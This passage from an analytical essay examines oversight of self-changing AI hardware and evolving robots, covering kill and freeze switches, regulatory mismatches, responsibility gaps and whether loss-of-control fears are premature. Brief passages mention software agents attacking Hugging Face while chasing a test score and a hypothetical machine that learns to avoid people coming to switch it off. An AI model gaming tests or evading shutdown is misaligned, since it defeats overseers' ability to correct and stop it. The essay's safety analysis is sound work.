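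If these measures fail, people could use a kill switch. In their 2011 paper, Eiben and colleagues used the term for a way to shut the whole system down. The switch in the 2021 paper stops the reproduction facility, which prevents new robots but leaves the existing ones running. Either switch helps only if somebody notices the problem in time, which could be hard with a rare variant like the one among the cleaning robots. The shutdown itself must also not do too much harm. The 2011 paper says that a kill switch is needed most where secure isolation would defeat the purpose, as with robots that work inside a patient's body, but a sudden shutdown could do particular harm there. Finally, somebody has to be willing to use the switch, and the 2021 paper asks whether people who came to see the robots as a form of life would regard this as switching off a machine or as killing.

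The 2011 paper also describes a milder "freeze switch", which stops further evolution once the robots have the required properties, without destroying them. People could use it on weaker evidence than a kill switch, because a false alarm would do less harm. If the robots are built from a digital file, people could freeze their evolution by making only exact copies. This relies on somebody being able to recognise when the robots are good enough, and on conditions not changing so much that a frozen design becomes dangerous. It also stops only inherited change, so each robot could still learn and wear out.

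Eiben and colleagues acknowledge that an adapting population may adapt to each of these measures, so people would have to keep revising them.

Eiben and colleagues conclude that their proposals largely satisfy the tracking condition but not yet the tracing condition, because nobody understands well enough how robot evolution would unfold. They are too generous about tracking. People can learn whether the robots serve human interests by counting them and forecasting their traits, but the robots don't respond to those interests until somebody acts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, however, apply the condition to a whole system, including its human operators, so the robots, the inspectors and the switch could satisfy it together, but only for problems that the inspectors catch in time.

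### What is easier and harder with hardware

A physical learner is easier to contain than software. It is in one place, and what it has learned is held in its material, so nobody can send that learning over a network in a few minutes. It also depends on people for power and parts. Even if it could plan and had reason to resist shutdown, people would have only one device to switch off. Shutting down a computer that runs an AI model, by contrast, may leave identical copies running elsewhere.

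A physical learner can be much harder to understand and repair than a software model. The table compares a software model with the two main kinds of self-changing hardware, based on how each one works.

| What people may want to do | Software model | Transistor network | Nanowire network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop it | Cut the power to every copy | Cut the power | Cut the power |
| Stop it learning | Leave its stored numbers unchanged | Use its learning switch, though the settings then leak away | Not possible while signals pass through it |
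| Read its state | Read every number, though their meaning may be obscure | Measure its gate voltages | Measure only the combined response |
| Restore an earlier state | Load a saved copy | In principle, reset the recorded voltages | Not possible once wires have burnt |
| Apply one test to every copy | Yes, in the same conditions | Partly, because components differ | No |

The entry about leaking shows that a freeze switch can fail even on a single device, because the device's behaviour can change after learning has stopped. The digital storage that the Pennsylvania group expects to need would prevent this and also make the network easier to inspect and copy.

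Differences between devices limit what testing can achieve. Suppose a company has 10,000 learning devices that have each adapted to a different home, and inspectors test 300 at random without finding a fault. If 1 per cent of the devices were faulty, the chance of such a clean result would still be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

or about 5 per cent. The inspectors therefore can't comfortably rule out 100 faulty devices, and their result becomes less informative as the devices go on learning. On the other hand, the devices are less likely to share one flaw that exposes them all at once, which is Schneier's worry about mass-produced machines.

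A device that learns locally can be harder to withdraw than an online model. A company can withdraw an online model from everyone in an afternoon, but it may have to send someone to find a device that learns by itself in a mine or a field.

### Moving the learning back to the factory

One way to avoid most of these problems is to build hardware that does not learn in use. *Physical Foundation Models* (Wright, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes building a large trained neural network permanently into a material. In its main example, tiny variations in a block of glass bend light as it passes through, and the pattern that comes out is the network's answer. The company Taalas has already wired a language model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) into an ordinary digital chip. Wright and colleagues roughly estimate that devices like the glass block could hold between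 a trillion and a billion billion parameters, but nobody has yet built one with even a trillion.

One argument is that models built into hardware might be easier to regulate because learning would happen mainly between hardware generations. Engineers would train a model and build it into the hardware. While in use, the devices could record surprises and lessons without acting on them. People would then choose which records to use in training the next model, and test that model before release. Oversight would resemble approving a new product, and inspectors would not have to track millions of devices as each one changed. A fixed model would also be harder for an outsider to tamper with.

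This would deal with much of the drift that makes a learning device hard to oversee, but would not ensure that the model had the right goal to begin with. A network that has stopped learning can still pursue an outcome skilfully, as the Go network does. A mistake built into glass is also difficult to correct, and Wright and colleagues acknowledge that engineers might have to alter the device physically. Devices would differ slightly from the start, and heat or cosmic radiation would change them further. They would therefore need regular inspection, but nobody yet knows which signs of failure to look for.

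Wright and colleagues also hope that physical laws could constrain such a model in ways that rewriting its code could not undo. This is plausible for limits on speed or energy, but it is much less clear how a law of physics could prevent a model from giving harmful advice. Wright and colleagues describe themselves as applied physicists who are far from experts in AI safety, and they say they don't know the answers to the safety questions they raise.

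The proposal also has a gap. The fixed part would usually need programmable equipment around it to adapt it to particular tasks, and if that equipment could learn, much of the problem would return. A rule that relied on fixed hardware would therefore have to cover the equipment too.

A machine that gives up learning in use is less able to adapt to damage or new conditions. The Pennsylvania networks can retrain after someone cuts out a resistor, but a fixed model cannot. A walking robot with a bent leg might have to limp until somebody repaired it, and one that met an unfamiliar surface might have to wait for the next hardware generation, perhaps a year later. Some accidents happen because a machine fails to adapt. The loss would matter little for a language model in a data centre, but a great deal for a robot sent into a deep mine because it can adapt on the spot.

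A compromise would be to let a robot learn only during supervised sessions, then test it and lock its settings before it goes back to work. The learning switch on the transistor network already allows something like this, provided engineers can stop the settings from leaking. This would slow adaptation, but each test result would stay valid for longer.

Fixed hardware may not stay the preferred option even if it works. Wright and colleagues describe it as a manageable step towards the ultimate machine-learning hardware, which would learn in its own material as a brain does.

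### Rules written for fixed models

Existing rules mostly assume that a model stops changing before anyone inspects it. In *Governance at the Edge of Architecture*, Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026) examine how well those rules fit neuromorphic (brain-inspired) systems, which often communicate through brief electrical spikes. They focus on the European Union's AI Act and a voluntary framework from NIST, the American standards agency, and find three mismatches.

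The clearest problem is inspection. Both frameworks expect developers to document how a system works, and the usual auditing methods assume that auditors can examine a stable set of internal numbers. If the hardware alters its own connections during use, those numbers change and the documentation no longer describes the system. Rules about data have a similar problem. The Act requires developers of high-risk systems to document their training data and check its quality, but a device that learns from whatever happens around it has no finished dataset to check. It may also learn from people who never agreed to take part.

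Their third mismatch is less convincing. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Kashif and colleagues argue that neuromorphic chips could stay under such thresholds because they do more with less computation. They cite IBM's NorthPole chip, which ran a language model about 73 times more energy-efficiently than a leading graphics processor. But that figure is for running a trained model, and the threshold counts training operations, so the chip's efficiency would not exempt the model. The argument would apply to a powerful system that learned on neuromorphic hardware, but they don't give an example of one.

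They propose measuring how much a chip is changing. Many neuromorphic chips can raise a flag whenever a learning rule alters a connection, so a regulator could ask for the ratio

WTR = number of connections changed in a period / total number of connections

If 2,000 of a chip's million connections change in an hour, the ratio is 0.002. A jump to 0.15 would suggest that the chip was adapting to something new or that somebody had tampered with it, and people could restrict it until they found out which. The chip could report this ratio without revealing its settings.

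This is a practical alarm for sudden change, but a poor guide to slow change. At a steady 0.002 an hour, the chip could alter every connection once in 500 hours, or about three weeks, without the ratio rising. The ratio is also the same whether a change is useful or harmful. Calculating it requires counting connections, which isn't easy in a nanowire network. Kashif and colleagues suggest that regulators classify hardware partly by how easily people can govern it. On that basis, a nanowire network would face stricter limits than a chip with flags.

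They also recommend building features such as secure logs into the hardware from the start. This fits well with Baum and colleagues' advice to set limits in advance, which they think could count as human oversight under Article 14 of the Act. A device built without a way to record its changes would be hard to bring under such rules later.

### When nobody designed the fault

Sometimes a self-changing system does harm through a feature that no person designed. Suppose a cleaning robot 40 generations after the first one injures a child because its arm swings wider than any earlier robot's. The engineers wrote the program that mixes and mutates the designs, but none of them designed that arm. The facility tested the robot, and the owner used it as instructed.

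Philosophers call such a case a responsibility gap if nobody is responsible for the harm. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) describes meaningful human control as the control that is supposed to prevent these gaps. If the facility skipped a test to save money, the tracing condition applies straightforwardly, because the facility's managers made the decisive mistake earlier, as the drunk driver did. If everyone took reasonable care and the arm came from an unlucky combination of harmless features, there may be no such mistake.

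Eiben and colleagues say it is unclear how far the designers of an evolutionary process can be responsible for its effects several generations later. They note that people could log every robot's genotype and ancestry. This would help investigators find out when a fault first appeared and which other robots inherited it, but it may not lead them to a person, because the fault may have evolved without anyone choosing it. If a device has changed through years of use without keeping a record, investigators might not even be able to tell when the fault began.

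Baum and colleagues offer a way to close the gap without claiming that somebody was at fault. They argue that whoever sets a system to work is answerable for what it does, because that person had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. Being answerable in this sense means owing the people affected an explanation of one's decisions, even if those decisions were reasonable. The company that bred the cleaning robots would have to explain why it let their arms vary, what it tested and when it would have stopped.

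Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that blaming people who lacked the relevant control can be unfair and hard to enforce in court. Their warning is compatible with holding people answerable, as long as being answerable doesn't automatically mean being guilty. The law already separates the two to some extent, since strict liability can require compensation without fault, while criminal responsibility usually depends on knowledge and intention.

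Making someone answerable for a machine gives them a reason to pay for tests, logs and limits before anything goes wrong, though it doesn't give them the power to stop the machine. Eiben and colleagues think that people cannot control robot evolution effectively unless somebody takes responsibility for each part of it in advance. A reproduction facility would need to decide who may use the kill switch, and on what evidence, before it released its first robot.

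## The objection that the fear is premature

Nobody has a material that learns, moves about and builds more of itself, so a sceptic can fairly ask why anyone should spend time and money now on deciding who may use a kill switch. But people who call the fear premature use the word for at least four different claims, and evidence for one may do little to support the others.

### Four meanings of "premature"

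The most extreme version of the objection is that the danger is impossible. That would be true only if physics or logic ruled it out, which is hard to believe given what living things do. Animals learn by changing their own tissue, and bacteria find energy, repair themselves and multiply, so matter can do all of these things. Nobody yet knows whether people can build a machine that does them.

More often, people mean that the danger is distant. The small size of today's networks supports this, but it isn't enough to determine whether the danger is fifteen years away or two hundred.

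Others mean that warning signs will come before the danger does, as Rodney Brooks argued about hostile machines. This is a different claim from saying that the danger is far off, since a major earthquake may be a century away and still come without warning.

People may also mean that working on the danger now is a poor use of effort. Whether they are right depends on what else the researchers could be doing, how long the work takes and whether anyone knows how to begin. If preparation takes decades, it makes sense to start while the danger is still distant. Even when the danger is close, preparing for it is a waste if nobody has a useful idea.

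These meanings are easily confused. A foresight report from King's College London called speculation about superhuman machines premature. Taken literally, that is a complaint about how people spend their attention, and it doesn't imply that such machines are impossible or far away. Christine Aicardi, who co-wrote the report, also worked on a study of how to manage such risks. *Accompanying technology development in the Human Brain Project*, by Aicardi, Fothergill and colleagues, considers how that ten-year European project could manage the existential risk of general AI alongside the nearer hazards of specialised AI. Someone can consistently find the speculation premature and still want a project to plan for the risks.

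### The case for watching self-assembled hardware

Rager and Webster's 2023 argument starts with why companies might invest in nanowire networks. Conventional chips are running into physical limits and use a great deal of energy. Nanowire networks might do better because they could store and process information in the same place, which saves moving data. The time an ordinary processor takes to multiply a list of *N* numbers by an *N*-by-*N* table grows with *N*², whereas an ideal in-memory device would take the same time for any *N*. The wires also settle into place by themselves, so manufacturers might not need the clean rooms and precise lithography that chips require. If these advantages hold up, Rager and Webster expect the technology to attract investment, and companies seeking profit to put capability ahead of safety.

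Engineers would then run AI on networks whose structure they don't know. In the online version of their paper, Rager and Webster say they knew of no active research on interpreting AI at the hardware level. They also worry that benchtop kits for making the networks could reach researchers and later hobbyists. Governments would find such a field hard to monitor, and one careless person could act alone. They see similar concerns about biosafety and 3D-printed weapons.

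The weakest step in the argument is the claim that this hardware can already be physically scaled about as well as modern graphics processors. The paper's own figures support that claim only in part.

| | Nanowire network | Graphics processor |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes per square millimetre | 10 million | 66 million |
| Nodes in the whole device | 160 million | 54.2 billion |
| Highest signal rate, per second | 1 billion | 1.6 billion |
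| Energy per operation | 0.01 picojoules | 1 picojoule |

The signal rates are close, but the processor has about 340 times as many nodes, and engineers chose where each one went. The hundredfold energy advantage comes from measurements of single pulses, because Rager and Webster had no figures for the repeated pulses that a working network would handle. It also depends on a conversion factor between two kinds of operation, which they derived from one image-recognition task and could differ for other tasks.

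They recommend only that funders pay people who already build the hardware to work on its safety, so that software safety specialists lose little time from more urgent problems. An effective response, they say, "may require action prior to new technologies being realized". This is a claim about when to start work, so a critic can't refute it just by pointing out that nanowires are nowhere near dangerous.

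### Their counterarguments three years on

Rager and Webster raise four objections to their own case, and later research has strengthened some of them and weakened others.

The objection from slow progress is that other technologies will decide the course of advanced AI before this hardware becomes practical. It looks stronger than it did in 2023. Researchers have since trained nanowire junctions through feedback, but the largest contrastive transistor network in hardware still has 32 elements. Software has advanced much faster. Binder (2026) reports in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that AI systems have begun to produce original proofs on long-standing mathematical problems, and that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. Rager and Webster reply that no forecast has been published, but the lack of one is not evidence that the hardware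 will matter in time.

Another objection is that existing safety research would carry over if ordinary computers could simulate the hardware. Rager and Webster think such simulation is often infeasible at scale. Later evidence varies by hardware. Pandey and colleagues simulated contrastive networks with thousands of transistors, so engineers can study such circuits long before anyone builds them. Kasdorf and colleagues can simulate nanowire networks in general, but not a particular one whose junctions nobody can measure. A simulation might show what such networks tend to do without showing what the network in a particular machine has become.

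The simulation objection also partly undermines itself, because people would have little reason to build the hardware unless simulating it on ordinary computers were slower or more expensive. But engineers might still be able to afford a simulation that cost a hundred times as much as the device if they used it only for occasional safety tests.

The objection that experiments don't support adaptive rewiring is about half as strong as it was, because feedback can now train a nanowire network by reweighting its connections, though apparently not yet by rewiring them. Rager and Webster reply that the rate of progress is highly uncertain. That is a fair reason to keep an eye on the field, which takes little effort, but a poor reason for a large research programme, because progress in many other speculative technologies is also highly uncertain.

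Finally, the networks may always need specialised laboratories. Rager and Webster think this likely if production strictly requires expensive equipment such as electron microscopes. But they point out that techniques in molecular biology have spread well beyond the best laboratories. Kits can first help other scientists repeat an experiment, and later be sold to hobbyists.

For now, a hobbyist can't get hardware that is cheap, large and trainable all at once, so uncontrolled experiments in garages are a weak reason for concern. Nanowire networks, one of the two main kinds, may turn out to be cheap to make, but people can't yet train them to do much. Contrastive networks, the other kind, can be trained, and a skilled amateur could probably assemble one with 32 elements, but one with millions would have to come from a chip factory.

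### One paragraph in the roadmap

Rager and Webster also argue that the field neglects safety. Their evidence is the *2022 roadmap on neuromorphic computing and engineering*, a review by Christensen, Dittmann and colleagues, nearly sixty researchers in all. They say that its 97 pages include a single paragraph on the emergence of misaligned AI.

That is accurate for the ethics chapter, the last of the roadmap's 31. In it, Martin Ejsing Christensen of the Danish Council on Ethics and Sune Holm of the University of Copenhagen mostly discuss privacy, opacity, bias, manipulation, autonomous vehicles and weapons, and energy use. They then turn to three "more speculative" questions: mass unemployment, robot rights and the so-called singularity.

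According to the three-sentence paragraph on the singularity, technological development might produce general AI that surpasses human intelligence and begins to control further AI development, in ways that may not serve human interests and might even threaten human existence. Some people question whether this is likely, while others think even a slight risk deserves serious attention because the consequences could be so bad. In the accepted manuscript, the references for these positions look swapped. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book-length argument for concern, is cited for the doubt, and an essay by the philosopher Luciano Floridi whose title describes true AI as "utterly implausible" is cited for taking the risk seriously.

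The paragraph does not explain how brain-inspired hardware would make such machines more likely or harder to control. Ejsing Christensen and Holm say that the ethical questions they raise apply to all AI, but that this technology may make some of them more pressing. They describe finding out exactly how as a central task for future work. They also see an ethical benefit in the technology, which might cut power consumption by up to a thousandfold. Anyone who wants to slow the research would have to weigh that benefit against the risk.

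One short paragraph is weak evidence of neglect, since a roadmap for materials and circuits would naturally cover runaway AI only briefly. The preceding chapter, by Silvia Tolu and Roberto Galeazzi, is stronger evidence. They predict that robots will make significant progress in self-configuration, self-healing, self-protection and self-assembly over the coming decades. They acknowledge ethical, social and legal issues but place them outside the chapter's scope. The roadmap therefore covers the abilities that matter most to the loss-of-control argument in one chapter and runaway AI in another, without connecting them.

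### How fast hardware can improve

The speed of manufacturing gives sceptics a better argument than the size of today's networks. A machine that redesigns its hardware has to wait for new parts and then test them. If each generation takes a year, ten generations take ten years, whereas engineers can revise software in days. Suppose each generation of hardware is 20 per cent better than the last. After ten years the machine is

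1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2

times as good as when it started. A program that gets a new version every three days goes through about 1,217 versions in that time. It needs to improve by only 0.15 per cent per version to keep pace, because 1.0015¹²¹⁷ is also about 6.2.

Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* why physical improvement is slow even when the body stays the same. A software agent can rewrite its own code, run automatic tests on many versions at once and often restore an old version if the new one is worse. A robot arm that is learning to grasp cups needs time for every attempt, and someone or something has to put the cup back. Its gripper wears as it practises, so conditions change between attempts. If it breaks the cup, restoring the old software won't repair it. A sensor may also indicate a secure grip when the cup is about to slip, and training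 then reinforces the mistake.

Changing the body is harder still. Feng and colleagues distinguish reconfiguration within an existing hardware design from transformation, which alters the design itself. They find that transformation remains largely unrealised because new hardware may need lengthy design, fabrication and validation. *Physical AI* envisages reliable local computing and reproducible testing over about five years, modular machines with reusable interfaces over five to ten, and reconfigurable bodies only in more distant research. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) likewise treats the evolution of computing hardware and robot bodies as a longer-term target. These are research priorities and not forecasts of danger, but they give little support for expecting machines to redesign themselves soon.

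Luo and colleagues also ask whether any physical machine has improved the way it improves. Suppose the arm keeps missing the cup. More practice may make it better at grasping, and changing which attempts it collects or how it scores them may make it better at learning to grasp. For self-improvement to be recursive, what the system has learned from earlier repairs must also make its next repair better, and the improved repairer must then help to improve itself. Luo and colleagues find evidence of better behaviour and better learning procedures in the physical studies they review, but no study isolates a gain from recursion.

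It would be easy to claim such a gain too soon. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) notes that if people also debug a learning procedure or give it a newer underlying model, its success doesn't show what the machine's own revisions achieved. The paper also says that simulated designs, fabricated hardware and autonomous physical redesign should be treated as separate kinds of evidence. Bongard, Zykov and Lipson's 2006 robot shows why. According to the paper, the robot tested its own movements to build a model of its body, then used the model to find a way of moving after damage. This self-modelling is impressive, and a planner with the goal of protecting itself would need something similar, but the robot recovered a lost ability and did not redesign its hardware.

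The speed objection is strong against a sudden runaway in hardware design but much weaker against drift, because a learning device can change without new parts. The Pennsylvania transistor network learns within seconds, and a fault could develop just as quickly. A hardware generation also needn't take a year if the parts already exist. The Molecubes assembled a second tower in minutes because people had made the cubes beforehand. Manufacturing the parts takes the time, and a machine with access to a well-stocked warehouse could postpone that delay until the parts ran out.

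### Software that directs the factories

One reply to the speed objection is that the hardware doesn't have to improve itself. Software running on ordinary chips could improve quickly and then direct chip design, factories and robots.

80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes the software part. Suppose AI systems do the research on AI algorithms, and the number of chips stays the same. The crucial quantity is how many times the algorithms double in quality when research effort doubles once. Call it *r*. Better algorithms have the same effect as more researchers, so one doubling of effort leads to *r* further doublings, those lead to *r*² more, and so on. If *r* is 0.7, the total is

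1 + 0.7 + 0.49 + … ≈ 3.3 doublings

or about a tenfold gain, and then the process fades. If *r* is 1.2, each round is bigger than the last until something else stops it. According to 80,000 Hours, estimates from past research leave room for a value below one but give a good chance that it is higher.

This loop doesn't change the hardware. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the Oxford research institute Forethought, adds two loops that do, one in which AI improves chip technology and one in which it increases chip production. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, extend the idea to industry in general. They expect physical growth to start after the software explosion and to be slower.

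In their first stage, AI directs human workers. *The Industrial Explosion* estimates that workers could become about twice as productive, better-run organisations could triple output, and twice as many people could do manual work. Together these would multiply output by 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round to about 10. In the second stage, robots replace the manual workers in factories. Davidson and Hadshar argue that with present physical technology and fully automated mental work, the robots and factories could reproduce themselves about once a year. The last stage is nanotechnology.

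Binder gets a similar rate by another method. In Forethought's interview *How fast is post-AGI growth*, he uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to estimate how fast the economy could grow if labour were free. He gets a doubling time of roughly a year, even on conservative assumptions and with heavy regulation.

At that rate, the ten years in the speed objection are less reassuring. Ten generations that each improve a machine by 20 per cent make it about six times better, but ten doublings turn 1,000 robots into 1,024,000. Closure would also be less of a limit, because an industrial economy as a whole already makes the chips and motors that individual robots can't. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill, discusses why the case for recursive self-improvement is stronger in physical industry than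 in software. One plausible reason is that a second factory can add as much output as the first, whereas a second copy of an algorithm contains no new ideas.

These estimates depend on large assumptions. They start from a world in which AI can already do people's mental work, and the yearly doubling also requires robots that can do the manual work. Luo and colleagues cite evidence that giving robots more data from their own practice often brings modest gains that level off or even reverse. If manual skill stays hard for robots to learn, factories will need people for longer than these estimates imply. Davidson and Hadshar call their essay a rough research note, and the yearly figure is best read as showing that rapid growth is possible in principle, not as a prediction of when it will start.

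If the argument for a software-led route is right, physical danger could arrive sooner than research on self-changing hardware suggests, because the pace would depend on software. Nanowires and self-adjusting resistors would contribute little to that danger. The argument therefore answers the objection that the danger is distant, but it also strengthens the case for putting effort into software first.

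A factory's owner may not always be able to stop a faulty production line. If software orders the parts, runs the line and reports on the results, the owner may learn of the fault late and need a way to halt the line that doesn't depend on that software. The owner may also be unwilling to halt it. Binder argues that competition makes restraint unstable, and a company that stopped for a month would fall behind its competitors.

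### Acting too early and acting too late

Eiben and colleagues argue that people who wait for evolving robots to cause problems will act too late. The British scholar David Collingridge described this difficulty as a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People could easily change a technology's course early in its life, but they don't yet know enough to tell what needs changing. By the time they know, the technology is so entrenched that change is slow and expensive.

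The dilemma only half supports Eiben and colleagues, because it also implies that early controls may target the wrong thing. Suppose that in 2023 a government had read about self-assembled hardware and restricted networks that learn by rewiring. The rule would not have covered the experiments that followed, in which networks learned by reweighting. It might also have discouraged research on reading the state of a network, which would make the hardware safer.

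Collingridge favoured decisions that people can easily reverse if they prove mistaken, and several measures for this hardware qualify. Engineers can include a switch that stops learning, log changes as they happen and store settings digitally so that inspectors can read them. They can do all this without forecasting when the hardware will become dangerous. The measures also help with ordinary debugging, so they would be useful even if the danger never came. Justifying a ban or a large dedicated institute would require much better evidence.

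How long people can safely wait also depends on whether the system improves through hardware or software. Slow manufacturing gives people time to notice trouble between hardware generations, which favours the view that warnings will come first, while fast software gives them less time. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows that software agents can give a warning before any catastrophe, but those agents were chasing a test score. The attack is little evidence of how a drifting material would fail, and a material could drift for months without causing an incident that made the news.

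### Signs that would justify more concern

Because the timing is so uncertain, it helps to decide in advance which developments should change people's minds. Rager and Webster name long-term memory, control over plasticity and cheap kits for hobbyists. The table adds signs that follow from the other premises.

| Sign | Position in 2026 | What would raise concern |
|---|---|---|
| Durable memory | Silver traces usually fade within seconds, and stored gate voltages leak | A network that keeps a complex skill for months without power |
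| Self-directed rewiring | No known method teaches a network by breaking and mending wires | Thousands of connections that rearrange themselves to reduce errors, without an outside supervisor |
| Learning through actuators | Reward learning in contrastive networks exists only in simulation | A machine whose own material learns from what its movements achieve |
| High closure | Self-copying robots use ready-made modules | Robots that make their own motors and controllers from raw materials |
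| Recursive gains | No reviewed physical study isolates them | A repeatable test in which each improvement makes the next one easier |

The last sign needs a careful experiment, because a machine that gets steadily better may only be benefiting from practice. Engineers could let a robot revise its learning procedure twice, then compare its second revision with that of an identical robot that had the same number of trials but had lost what it learned from its first revision. If the robot that kept this knowledge consistently did better, its earlier experience of revising would be helping with later revisions. That would establish the first of Luo and colleagues' two steps. For the second, engineers would also have to show that the robot's improved skill at revising was helping to improve that same skill.

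Better memory could make a contrastive network easier to inspect and restore, but it could also make lasting goals more plausible. Rager and Webster also suggest watching for criticality, a state between order and disorder. If resistance in a nanowire network is too high, a signal soon dies out, and if it is too low, one signal can set off an avalanche of activity. A network processes information best between the two. Tracking criticality might therefore help engineers monitor a network's capabilities, but Rager and Webster accept that its link with intelligence is unclear. A network could also be exactly at the critical point without pursuing any goal.

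Combinations of signs deserve more attention than any single sign. For example, a machine with both durable memory and actuators could learn to avoid people who come to switch it off, and still avoid them a month later.
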